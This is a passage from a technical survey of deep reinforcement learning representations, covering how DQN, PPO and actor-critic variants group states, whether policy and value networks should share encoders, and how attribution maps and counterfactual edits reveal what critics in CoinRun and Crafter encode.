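In the 2 × 2 grid, a DQN must rank "right" above "up" in the top left cell and below it in the bottom right one. It could not do this if its activations for the two cells were identical, so the activations must differ somewhat, even if they are highly similar.

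The overlap between the two groupings is far too small to explain PPO's high average over pairs of states that share a best action. Halvagal and colleagues found that 30% of all pairs share a best action and 2.4% are MDP-symmetric. Although 62% of the MDP-symmetric pairs also share a best action, they make up only 5% of all the pairs that share one.

A network that grouped states purely by action should also give MDP-symmetric pairs above-average similarity, because 62% of them share a best action, compared with 30% of all pairs. PPO's similarity for these pairs stayed close to the average, so grouping by action cannot fully describe its representation.

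It is also unclear whether DQN's network encodes symmetry or only value. MDP-symmetric states always have the same optimal value, so a network that placed states of equal value close together would pass the same test. Halvagal and colleagues attribute the result to DQN's encoding of the value function, which in this maze produces the same grouping as the homomorphism. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing MDP-symmetric pairs of states with non-symmetric pairs of equal value.

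### Learning objective or data collection?

DQN and PPO differ in both what they learn and how they collect data. To separate these factors, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with deep SARSA. Deep SARSA learns action values like DQN, but uses data that the current policy collects, like PPO. Its training target uses the value of the next action the agent takes instead of the highest value available.

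DQN and PPO were retrained on a smaller maze with four levels of choices and random starting positions. SARSA's network grouped MDP-symmetric states together, as DQN's did, and grouped states only weakly by action. This suggests that the difference between DQN and PPO comes from learning values instead of a policy, not from how the agent collects its data.

One weakness of the control is that Halvagal and colleagues helped SARSA learn by adding rewards based on distance to the goal. MDP-symmetric states are equally far from the goal, so these rewards may themselves have made the network more likely to group them.

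### Weaker results in Cartpole and Pong

No one has an exact list of MDP-symmetric states for most environments, so Halvagal and colleagues used mirror images as a substitute. They flipped states left to right in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and top to bottom in the video game Pong. Because the optimal policy was unknown, they counted two states as policy-symmetric if the trained agent chose the same action in both.

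In Cartpole, DQN and PPO both gave similar representations to states with the same action, while the representations of states with opposite actions had negative similarity. The clear contrast between the two algorithms in the maze therefore disappeared for policy symmetry. However, only DQN gave mirrored states a higher similarity than random pairs of states.

In Pong, DQN's similarity for mirrored states was only slightly above the baseline, and DQN did not group states by action. PPO did group them by action, but only in its later layers and most strongly at the actor head. This is unsurprising, because layers so close to the output compute the action. The Pong result is therefore weak evidence that PPO organises its whole encoder around actions.

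### Does the grouping help in a new game?

Halvagal and colleagues expected DQN's representation to transfer better to a new game, because games can share a mirror symmetry even when their actions differ. They trained agents on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, replaced the head, and trained them on another game for 20 million. The table compares their final average episode rewards with those of agents trained only on the second game.

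| First game → second game | DQN, second game only | DQN, both games | PPO, second game only | PPO, both games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong → Breakout | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Space Invaders → Breakout | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Breakout → Pong | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Space Invaders → Pong | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Breakout → Space Invaders | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
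| Pong → Space Invaders | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

Pretraining raised DQN's score in five of the six cases and lowered PPO's in five. But each figure is an average of only three runs, and most of DQN's gains are smaller than the standard deviation of the scores. The clearest exception is the gain in the transfer from Space Invaders to Breakout.

Shared symmetry explains only part of this pattern. Breakout and Space Invaders have left-right symmetry, while Pong has top-bottom symmetry. As shared symmetry would predict, DQN's largest gain came from Space Invaders to Breakout, and its one large loss came from Space Invaders to Pong. But going from Breakout to Space Invaders brought almost no gain, and the other three transfers to or from Pong all brought gains despite the different symmetries.

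In a further test, rotating the observations affected DQN's performance less than PPO's. But longer pretraining removed the benefit. After 200 million steps on the first game, most transfers had no effect or a harmful one, though each case was run only once. Halvagal and colleagues suspect that networks trained for so long lose some of their ability to learn.

The experiments show at most a correlation between grouping MDP-symmetric states and transferring well, since DQN and PPO differ in many other ways. Halvagal and colleagues have proposed, but not run, a causal test that involves training PPO with an additional objective that makes it group MDP-symmetric states and checking whether its transfer improves.

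### The same measurement in a language model

Halvagal and colleagues also gave a small version of the maze to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, without training it on the task. The prompt described 15 randomly numbered locations and the connections between them, and asked the model to navigate to a fixed goal. They recorded the model's activations at the end of the text naming the starting location, for six descriptions of the same maze.

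Locations with the same best action had similar activations in every format. MDP-symmetric locations had noticeably similar activations mainly when the prompt drew the maze as a tree in text characters. The similarity was weaker when the prompt listed the connections in order from the start, and hardly noticeable when the list was shuffled. This comparison was stricter than the one for the maze agents, because the researchers compared MDP-symmetric locations with all locations at the same depth in the tree.

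One network can therefore group states both by value and by best action, and the wording of a task can change how strongly each grouping appears. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that training language models with PPO or GRPO may shift their representations towards grouping by action, but they did not test this.

### How the task itself supplies features for values

Learning values can make a network reflect the structure of its task because the Bellman equation links the values of neighbouring states. When γ is close to 1, values tend to change gradually along the possible moves. They can still change abruptly between places that are close together on the screen, such as two cells on opposite sides of a wall.

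Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007), in *Proto-value Functions*, used this fact to construct features without any rewards. An agent first explores at random, and the algorithm links every two states that follow each other. It then forms a matrix called the graph Laplacian,

L = D − W

where W has a 1 for each linked pair of states and D lists each state's number of links on its diagonal. Applied to a function on the states, L adds up the differences between each state and its neighbours. Its eigenvectors are the functions that L merely rescales, and those with the smallest eigenvalues change most gradually from neighbour to neighbour. Mahadevan and Maggioni call them proto-value functions.

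They tested a normalised version of L on two rooms joined by a doorway, with 57 cells in all. The second proto-value function was negative throughout one room and positive throughout the other, so it separated the rooms even though the algorithm had no information about walls. A weighted sum of 20 such functions approximated the optimal values well, including the abrupt change at the wall.

A short calculation shows why gradual patterns matter most. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under a fixed policy and R the vector of expected rewards, the values are

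V = R + γPR + γ²P²R + …

If part of R is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ, each further step multiplies that part by γλ. Summed over all steps, it appears in V multiplied by 1/(1 − γλ). With γ = 0.9, this factor is 10 for λ = 1, about 1.8 for λ = 0.5 and 1 for λ = 0. Patterns that persist over many steps have eigenvalues near 1, so they dominate the value function.

Deep networks can learn this structure through bootstrapping. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analysed an environment with no rewards, where every true value is 0. Bootstrapped estimates still pick up information about the transitions on their way to 0, because each update moves a state's estimate towards a discounted average of its successors' estimates. Estimates trained on complete returns move straight to the true values and pick up no other information.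 Farebrother and colleagues (2023), in *Proto-Value Networks*, built on the same idea by adding extra prediction tasks to a deep network. Echchahed and Castro describe these tasks as predicting future rewards under random conditions.

Bootstrapping could also explain part of the labyrinth result. DQN and SARSA rely on it more than PPO does with λ = 0.95, the setting Halvagal and colleagues used. They did not vary λ, and the SARSA control cannot rule out this explanation because SARSA also bootstraps.

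## Should the policy and the value function share a representation?

PPO can train its actor and critic on one shared encoder or give each its own. Sharing lets the actor use features that the critic has learned. But a state's value can depend on which game level it belongs to even when the best action does not. A shared encoder can therefore learn details of the training levels that don't help the actor in new ones.

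### Same action, different values

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two levels of the ProcGen game Ninja. Both open with the same arrangement of agent, bombs and platform, and the best action in both is to move right. The levels have different backgrounds and lengths, and a PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, so with γ = 0.999, a common setting for ProcGen, the opening screen has a value of about 9.8 in the short level and 9.5 in the long one.

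The opening screen does not show how long the level is, so a critic can get the values of two levels of different lengths right only by recognising each level, for example by associating a black background with a higher value than a blue one. That association is useless in a new level. The policy doesn't need it, but in a shared encoder the background features also reach the policy head, which may come to depend on them.

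Raileanu and Fergus tracked PPO's value estimate during a Ninja level. For an agent trained on 200 levels, the estimate rose almost linearly as the agent approached the goal, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained. For an agent trained on 10,000 levels, which generalised better, the estimate did not rise linearly.

They also compared PPO agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents with larger value errors at the end of training scored higher on unseen levels. This is only weak evidence that learning accurate values does harm, because training on more levels raises both the value error and the score. More levels are harder to memorise, and the agent learns a more general policy from them.

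### Early attempts at separation

Giving the actor and critic separate networks, the obvious remedy, failed at first. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained PPO this way on ProcGen. It did far worse than with a shared network and made no visible progress in many games. Raileanu and Fergus attribute the failure to the policy's sparse, noisy training signal. The value error gives a denser and steadier signal, which an encoder that learns from images seems to need.

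Cobbe and colleagues wanted to separate the two functions for reasons other than generalisation. Two objectives that adjust the same weights can interfere with each other. Sharing also forces both to make the same number of passes over each batch of data, although value learning tolerates more passes than policy learning. Their algorithm, phasic policy gradient (PPG), alternates between two phases:

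- In the policy phase, PPG trains separate actor and critic networks with PPO's usual objectives for 32 rounds.
- In the auxiliary phase, PPG trains an extra value head on the actor's network, using the data from all 32 rounds. A penalty discourages any change in the actor's action probabilities.

Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) gives the actor an extra value head, used only to distill value information into the actor's encoder. PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every ProcGen game.

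A single-network version of PPG did almost as well. It let the value error change the shared layers only during the auxiliary phase, not during the policy phase. Much of PPG's advantage therefore seems to come from controlling how value learning changes the actor's encoder, which doesn't require a second encoder.

Raileanu and Fergus removed value prediction from the actor's network altogether. In their algorithm DAAC, the actor's network learns to predict advantages instead. An advantage compares actions within a state, so it should depend less than a value does on how much of the level remains. A second version, IDAAC, adds a small network trained to predict which of two observations came first in an episode, given the actor's representations of them. IDAAC trains the actor's encoder to make this prediction impossible. The table gives average scores on ProcGen as a percentage of PPO's.

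| Algorithm | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the training levels, while DAAC and IDAAC did best on unseen ones. Raileanu and Fergus also tested two variants on four games. One made DAAC's actor predict values instead of advantages, and the other added advantage prediction to an ordinary shared PPO network. Both generalised worse than DAAC.

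### What separate encoders learn

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what each encoder extracts. They used mutual information, written I(X;Y), which is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. It is zero if X and Y are independent. With Z as the representation of a state and Z′ as that of the next state, their four measures are:

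- Level information, I(Z;L), is how well Z identifies the training level L.
- Value information, I(Z;V), is how well Z predicts V, which here means the discounted return the agent went on to receive.
- Action information, I((Z,Z′);A), is how well Z and Z′ together identify the action A that the agent took between them.
- Information linking consecutive states, I(Z;Z′), is how easily one can tell a pair of representations from consecutive steps from a pair taken from unrelated steps.

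Garcin and colleagues trained three algorithms on ProcGen, each with shared and with separate encoders. The algorithms were PPO, PPG and DCPG, a variant of PPG with delayed value targets that comes from *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). For PPO, the separate encoders differed from the shared one as follows:

| Measure | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
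|---|---|---|
| Level information, I(Z;L) | −20% | +35% |
| Value information, I(Z;V) | +37% | +41% |
| Action information, I((Z,Z′);A) | +23% | −48% |
| Consecutive states, I(Z;Z′) | −96% | +324% |

The actor's encoder kept more information about actions and less about levels, as expected of an encoder that needs only enough information to choose the best action. The critic's encoder did the reverse. It also linked consecutive states far more strongly, which fits the Bellman equation.

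These percentages are rough. The estimates rely on distances between neighbouring points in a sample of 4,096 time steps, and the method sometimes underestimates the information in raw screen images.

Garcin and colleagues also proved that a representation keeps the Markov property under the current policy if its action information and the information linking its consecutive states are both as high as in the environment. Separation raised one of these measures and lowered the other in each encoder, and the sum of the two did not correlate significantly with performance. Neither network seems to benefit from representing the environment's dynamics completely.

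Separated PPO also performed better, even against a shared model with four times as many parameters, so the extra capacity of a second encoder does not explain the gain. But the training schedules also differed. For each batch, separated PPO trained the actor for one pass and the critic for nine, while shared PPO trained both for three. Cobbe and colleagues had found that a single pass is close to optimal for the actor once the critic gets its own training. The schedule may therefore explain some of the improvement, and perhaps why separation worked here after failing in 2020.

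### The assembly line

Garcin and colleagues use an invented task to show why the two encoders diverge. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It sees the specifications for the current level, the parts on the line and the part it must inspect next. A correct decision earns a higher reward than a mistake. Accepting a defective part ends the episode, which otherwise ends after the last part. Levels differ in their specifications and in the number and order of parts.

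Suppose a correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns 0, and γ is 0.9. An optimal agent is always right, so a state's value depends only on how many parts are left. The value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 with three parts left, 1.9 with two, and 1 with one.

Garcin and colleagues define the best representation as the smallest one that allows the lowest possible training loss. The actor's best representation has two states, "accept" and "reject". If defects occur independently, the current state gives no information about the next, so I(Z;Z′) is zero. The critic's best representation of a three-part line has one state for each value: 2.71, 1.9 and 1. Each state leads predictably to the next, so I(Z;Z′) is high. The critic's representation also contains information about the level, because only levels with many parts reach the higher values.

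An agent that received only the critic's representation would know how many parts were left but not whether the current one was defective. If half of all parts are defective, accepting and rejecting are equally likely to be right, but accepting risks ending the episode. The agent's best policy is therefore to reject everything, which earns half the optimal return on average. The actor's representation is just as inadequate for the critic, because it groups together states worth 2.71, 1.9 and 1 under "accept".

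A single encoder could still serve both heads by distinguishing all six combinations of decision and parts left, so the example doesn't show that sharing must fail. But a shared encoder has to carry information that one of its heads does not need. This extra information uses up capacity, and the policy head may learn to rely on the portion of it that is specific to the training levels.

### Does level information limit generalisation?

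Using separate representations reduces this problem but does not remove it, because knowing the level can also help the actor during training. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) compares this to speed-running, where players who have memorised a level jump without looking because they know the landing spot is safe. The paper proves that a policy using only information that generalises can get less reward on a finite set of training levels than one that identifies the level.

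Their experiments on CoinRun fit this account. An agent trained on 500 levels earned 9.74 out of 10 on those levels and 7.47 on unseen ones. An agent trained on unlimited levels earned 9.14 on the same 500 levels and 9.05 on unseen ones.

Garcin and colleagues relate the generalisation gap to the level information in the actor's representation, Z_A:

generalisation gap ≤ √( (2D²/|L|) · I(Z_A;L) )

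Here |L| is the number of training levels, and D is chosen so that every value lies between −D/2 and D/2. The reasoning is that a policy can benefit from the peculiarities of its training levels only as far as it depends on those levels, and that these peculiarities average out when there are many levels.

In a game whose values never exceed 10, D is 20, so with 200 training levels the bound is 2 · √I(Z_A;L). If the representation always identified the level, I(Z_A;L) would be ln 200, or about 5.3, and the bound would be about 4.6. With four times as many levels and the same information, the bound would be half as large.

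Such a bound limits how large the gap can be but does not predict its size. The actor in separated PPG extracted about 76% of the level information in its observations, compared with 52% in separated PPO, yet PPG performed better. Some level information is also sometimes unavoidable. If one assembly line has more defective parts than the others, even a perfect actor will be in the "reject" state more often there, so its state carries some information about which line it is on.

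A more basic difficulty is that Garcin and colleagues derive their bound from one by Bertran and colleagues, which limits only the average gap over all the training sets that might have been drawn. The gap for a particular training set can be larger. The information term in the original bound measures how much the learned policy depends on which levels were in the training set, whereas Garcin and colleagues measured how well a trained agent's activations distinguish the training levels from one another.

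Measured level information is a useful sign of overfitting, but a low figure does not guarantee that an agent will generalise. Suppose an actor has memorised which parts in the training levels are defective, and its representation contains only "accept" or "reject". If defects are equally common in every level, this representation contains no information about the level, so the formula gives a gap of zero. The actor would still fail on parts it had never seen.

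### Should the actor learn to predict values?

The results so far seem to conflict. Raileanu and Fergus found that training the actor's network to predict values harms generalisation, and Garcin and colleagues found that PPO improved when they stopped this training entirely. But PPG also trains its actor to predict values, and it performs even better than PPO without this training. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, PPG's actor received four times as many value-prediction updates as the shared network in PPO.

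The explanation seems to lie in what kind of value information the actor learns. Value information can be split into two parts:

I(Z;V) = I(Z;V|L) + [ I(Z;L) − I(Z;L|V) ]

The term I(Z;V|L) is the information Z contains about value once the level is known. For example, in every level, a state close to the goal is worth more than one far from it. The part in brackets is specific to the level, such as the association between a black background and a high value, and only this part adds to the information about the level.

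The training data affect which features the actor learns. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, each round of PPO used 16,384 time steps, while PPG's auxiliary phase combined 32 rounds, or about 524,000 steps. A feature that predicts value across such a large and varied set is more likely to predict it in new levels.

Garcin and colleagues tested this by varying the amount of data in PPG's auxiliary phase. Performance and the actor's information about value rose only when that phase used large, varied batches. The actor's information about the level rose mainly because of the extra updates. Predicting value can therefore help the actor, given enough varied data. The extra information about the level appears to be a side effect that the benefits outweigh.

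*PPG Reloaded* (2023) reached a similar conclusion in experiments on all 16 ProcGen games. It found that PPG did not need the critic's extra passes over the data, which Cobbe and colleagues had partly credited for its success, or infrequent auxiliary phases, which they had called critical. Frequent distillation worked just as well as long as the data stayed varied and the penalty for changing the policy stayed strong enough.

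Results with other training objectives for the actor support the same explanation. Garcin and colleagues found that training the actor to predict the environment's dynamics helped PPG and DCPG, which use large batches for this objective, but not PPO. Data augmentation, which varies the input images, helped all three. The MICo objective, which makes distances between representations reflect differences in value, usually hurt performance. The researchers suggest that whether what the actor learns holds across levels matters more than which quantity it learns to predict.

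Raileanu and Fergus found it important to train the actor to predict advantages as well, but doing so made no noticeable difference in Garcin and colleagues' later experiments. A separate actor may have needed an extra training signal only under the training schedules used in the earlier work.

### How a separate critic still affects the actor

Separating PPO's actor and critic networks increased the value information in the actor's encoder by 37%, even though the actor was no longer trained to predict values. After the separation, the critic affects the actor only through the advantage estimates. Garcin and colleagues considered two ways value information could reach the actor through these estimates. The actor's encoder might become better at extracting it, or the critic might lead the policy to situations whose observations contain more of it.

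To test this, they compared the value information in the actor's representation with the amount in the observations. The actor extracted about the same share of the available information in shared PPO (89%) and separated PPO (90%), but the observations contained more value information in separated PPO. This supports the idea that the critic affects which data the agent collects.

An agent that plays better might also produce more predictable returns, which would raise the value information in the observations without any influence from the critic. In another experiment, adding MICo to the critic usually raised this information, but it made the PPO agent play worse on ProcGen, which suggests that better play is not the whole explanation.

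Improving the critic's representation can therefore hurt the policy. Garcin and colleagues found that some objectives made value predictions more accurate but biased the data so much that the agent might not reach the best policy. The effects of different objectives also aren't additive. In PPO on ProcGen, applying MICo to the critic hurt performance and applying advantage prediction to the actor was roughly neutral, but using both sharply improved performance.

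### Telling the critic which level it is in

A separate critic still has to assign values to screens that look alike in levels of different lengths. If it cannot tell the levels apart, the best it can do is predict the average value. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects the actor's training.

In one of their examples, an easy and a hard environment share a state with two actions, and the same action is best in both. The right action earns 1 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one. The wrong action earns 0.9 and 0. Once the policy almost always takes the right action, a critic that cannot distinguish the environments predicts the average, 0.6. The advantages are then:

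| Environment and action | Return | Advantage, one value for both | Advantage, separate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, right action | 1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Easy, wrong action | 0.9 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Hard, right action | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Hard, wrong action | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

With one value for both environments, training reinforces the wrong action whenever the agent tries it in the easy environment, and discourages the right action in the hard one. These errors cancel on average, so the mean advantage under both critics is 0 for the right action and −0.15 for the wrong one. But the agent learns from individual samples, and each update changes which actions it samples next, so training can still go much worse with the single value.

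Liu and colleagues analysed this in one-step tasks with exact values, fixed rewards and the same best action in every environment. A critic with a separate value for each environment and a critic with one shared value both eventually lead to the best policy. With separate values, every update after some point raises the probability of the best action, but with a shared value, some updates keep lowering it however long training lasts if the best action's reward differs between environments.

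Their remedy is to give the critic, but not the actor, an arbitrary number that identifies the level. In one design, the critic has a separate value head for each level. In the other, called FiLM, the critic scales and shifts its features by amounts learned for each level. The critic isn't needed after training, so the actor can play new levels that have no number.

| Test on unseen levels | Ordinary critic | FiLM critic | One value head per level |
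|---|---|---|---|
| ProcGen, average score relative to the ordinary critic | 100% | 121.2% | 140.8% |
| BipedalWalker, average return | 90.7 | 155.6 | 190.4 |

Liu and colleagues trained the ProcGen agents on 200 levels of each game, half easy and half hard, and tested them on 600 others. The gains varied widely between games. With one value head per level, the score doubled in Bossfight, from 4.44 to 8.97, but fell slightly in Heist and Plunder. In BipedalWalker, they trained a simulated two-legged robot on 100 terrains and tested it on 100 new ones.

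Several controls suggest that the level number itself produced the gains. An ordinary critic with about five times as many parameters did not catch up on BipedalWalker. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, extra value heads helped when two levels had different gravity, but not when the levels were identical or when all the data went to a single head.

On BipedalWalker, using a separate critic network for each terrain led to slower learning than using one network with many heads, so the critics benefited from sharing features. When the actor was also given the level number, its returns collapsed on both training and unseen terrains.

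In BipedalWalker, the actor and critic already had separate networks, so the improvement there must have come from better training signals, not from keeping level-specific features out of the actor. In ProcGen, the actor and critic still shared an encoder, and only the value heads were specific to a level. Those heads could store each level's typical value in their own weights, so the encoder may not have needed to recognise levels. Liu and colleagues did not measure level information in the encoder or compare their method with PPG or separated PPO on ProcGen, so it is unclear how much a second encoder would add when the critic is already given the level.

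## What does a value function know about its environment?

A critic outputs one number per state, and the number does not show what it depends on. In CoinRun, a critic might give a state a high value because it detects a coin ahead or because it has memorised the level. Researchers tell such cases apart with counterfactual edits and with attribution maps, which mark the parts of the input that the output depends on.

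### How the two methods work

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) introduced a common kind of attribution map (or saliency map). A program blurs a small patch of the screen image, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. Repeating this for every patch gives a heatmap of the screen.

Other methods use the gradient, which is the change in the output for a tiny change in each input. The gradient at a single point can mislead, because an input may matter a lot at first and hardly at all once it is large. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual inputs. If F(a) is the value that the network computes from a list of numbers a, then

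attribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × (average of ∂F/∂aᵢ along the path from 0 to a)

The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), so they divide the value among the inputs. The same formula works for the activations of a hidden layer.

Suppose a toy critic computes the value d × p, where d is 1 if a diamond is in view and p is 1 if the agent has the pickaxe it needs to mine the diamond. When both inputs are 1, each gets an attribution of 0.5. A critic that computes 0.5d + 0.5p gives the same attributions in that case, but it would assign a value of 0.5 instead of 0 when a diamond is in view and the agent has no pickaxe to mine it.

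A counterfactual edit separates these two critics. The researcher takes a recorded state, removes the pickaxe, leaves everything else alone, and runs the frozen network on both versions. The value falls to 0 in the first critic and to 0.5 in the second. Editing both features gives four versions of the state, from which one can compute the interaction:

V(both) − V(diamond only) − V(pickaxe only) + V(neither)

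This is 1 for the product and 0 for the sum. The method requires a game whose state the researcher can edit. The edits can produce states unlike any in training, where the network's output may mean little.

### Do saliency maps support the explanations drawn from them?

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three had more direct experimental support. Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own on agents they had trained with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, using versions of two Atari games that let them edit the game state.

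In Breakout, the saliency map was bright around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved or mirrored the wall, the brightness did not follow the tunnel. The map may still have been accurate for the original frame, but the explanation that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels was too general.

In saliency maps of Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, randomised it, reset it or made it count down. These changes affected the agent's reward, typically because it died early, but the score's brightness followed nearly the same course as before. The maps therefore showed that the score mattered, but not how it affected the agent's play.

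In saliency maps for the game Amidar, enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and brightness and found almost no relationship between them, even when they moved the enemies on purpose. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need separate tests.

### Finding and removing features in CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested what their attribution maps suggested. They trained a PPO agent on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps and applied integrated gradients to the third of its five convolutional layers. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to group the attributions into a few directions in activation space. They labelled each direction by looking at the screens that activated it most, and found several, including directions for coins,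 buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

The maps explained some errors in the value function. Only the coin earns a reward, so the value function estimates the discounted probability of completing the level. In one frame the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network had mistaken a curved background shape for a coin. In another it fell from 94% to 85% because the network had mistaken the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

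To check the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that the next layer ignored one direction. The actor and critic shared these layers, so the edit could change the agent's behaviour. Each version played 10,000 levels:

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw direction removed | Left-moving enemy direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
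| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |

The edits mostly affected the intended hazard, which is much stronger evidence than a heatmap, but they were incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent hit one in 32% of levels. The edited agent hit them less often, so it must have had other ways of detecting them.

Some attributions also had the wrong sign, such as a positive contribution from a buzzsaw. Hilton and colleagues suspect correlated features are the cause. A coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the value by 2%, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. These choices give different values only when one feature appears without the other. This happened in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where agents ran to the end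 of the level and ignored a coin placed elsewhere.

### Do diverse levels produce interpretable features?

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only in agents trained on many game levels. They proposed that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as visual patterns, objects or rules, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. They called this the diversity hypothesis. CoinRun varies the placement of objects but has few visual patterns and simple rules, which would explain why the features for objects were clear while those in earlier and later layers were not.

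To test the idea, they trained two agents on each number of levels, and two researchers rated the features of each agent. The table averages the results:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Interpretability and generalisation both rise overall with the number of training levels, but the interpretability ratings are subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also sometimes guess the number of levels from how smoothly the value rose, and they stopped once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". More levels could also improve both interpretability and generalisation without one causing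 the other.

### Later work on attribution

Researchers have since made attribution more quantitative. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test, which is to remove the features that a map marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops. Newer methods do better on measures of this kind. For example, *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trained a network to produce the maps and reported more faithful ones than five earlier methods across six environments. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks maps over training and cites earlier work in which PPO agents' maps on Atari grew more similar to human gaze as the agents improved.

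These scores have the same weakness as the maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a medical-imaging study, notes that replacing features with a fixed value can distort the results because the network then receives unnatural images. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) notes that heatmaps of deep networks still lack a ground truth, because nobody knows the true reasons for a network's output. Counterfactual edits avoid part of this problem by testing a specific prediction about the output.

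### A critic in Crafter

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) uses such edits to study a PPO critic in Crafter. Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft with a new map in every episode, introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021). The agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters, and must eat, drink and sleep. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode. It also gets 0.1 for each health point it regains and −0.1 for each one it loses.

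Naderi and colleagues trained their agent in Craftax-Classic, a faster version of the game from *Craftax* (2024). They took the test states from 10,000 episodes played by a checkpoint saved after 10 billion steps. The agent had no memory, and its input was a list of 1,345 numbers. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), these numbers encode the type of block on each of the 7 × 9 visible tiles, nearby creatures, the inventory, and the agent's health, food, water and energy. The network therefore did not have to learn to recognise a diamond or a pickaxe from pixels.

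The expected-ordering test measures how often the critic ranks several versions of a state in the order the game's rules predict. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe. For the diamond test, the researchers took states in which the agent was about to mine its first diamond and removed the pickaxe, replaced every visible diamond with stone, or did both. The unedited version should have the highest value of the four. They excluded states in which the agent carried enough materials to make another pickaxe. The iron test used the same edits with iron and a stone pickaxe, and the plant test replaced a ripe plant with an unripe one.

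For inventory, they took one state from 20% of the way through each episode and one from 80%, then swapped the inventories. The later inventory should lower the value in both settings.

The water test measures how much visible water adds to the value. This added value should be positive, and larger when health is 2 and the water level is 0 than in the three cases where health, the water level or both are at the maximum of 9. The food test does the same with cows.

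The table compares the results with the rate for a critic whose outputs are random and independent. The last column shows whether a critic that only adds up a separate contribution from each input could pass.

| Test | Cases | Success rate | Chance rate | Could a simple sum pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% | Yes |
| Iron | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% | Yes |
| Ripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% | Yes |
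| Inventory | 10,000 | 89.1% | 25% | Yes |
| Water | 9,473 | 82.25% | 23.4% | No |
| Food | 9,692 | 83.24% | 23.4% | No |

For diamonds and iron, each of the four versions has a 25% probability of coming first by chance. The inventory test requires two comparisons to come out right, each with a probability of one half. Its chance rate would approach 50% if a random change in inventory tended to shift both settings in the same direction. For water and food, one particular difference out of four must be both positive and the largest, which has a probability of 15/64.

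Every result is far above chance, but random outputs are a weak baseline. The plant test requires only that a ripe plant add more to the value than an unripe one. The toy critic that computes 0.5d + 0.5p would pass the diamond test every time, because it gives the highest value to states with both features.

Indirect evidence suggests that the real critic combines the diamond and the pickaxe. If a pickaxe lowers the value when no diamond is in view, as the inventory result suggests, a simple sum would wrongly rank the diamond without the pickaxe first. But the inventory test swapped all the items at once, so it does not isolate the pickaxe's effect. Measuring the interaction defined above would directly test whether the critic combines the two.

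The water and food tests are more informative because the critic must combine what is on the map with the agent's needs to pass them. If it simply added the two, visible water would raise its value estimate by the same amount at every water level. Most failures involved the effect of health. In 98.5% of low-health states, visible water raised the estimate more when the agent was thirsty than when it was not. But for a thirsty agent, water raised the estimate more at low health than at full health in only 85.6% of cases.

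### Why the value fell as the inventory filled

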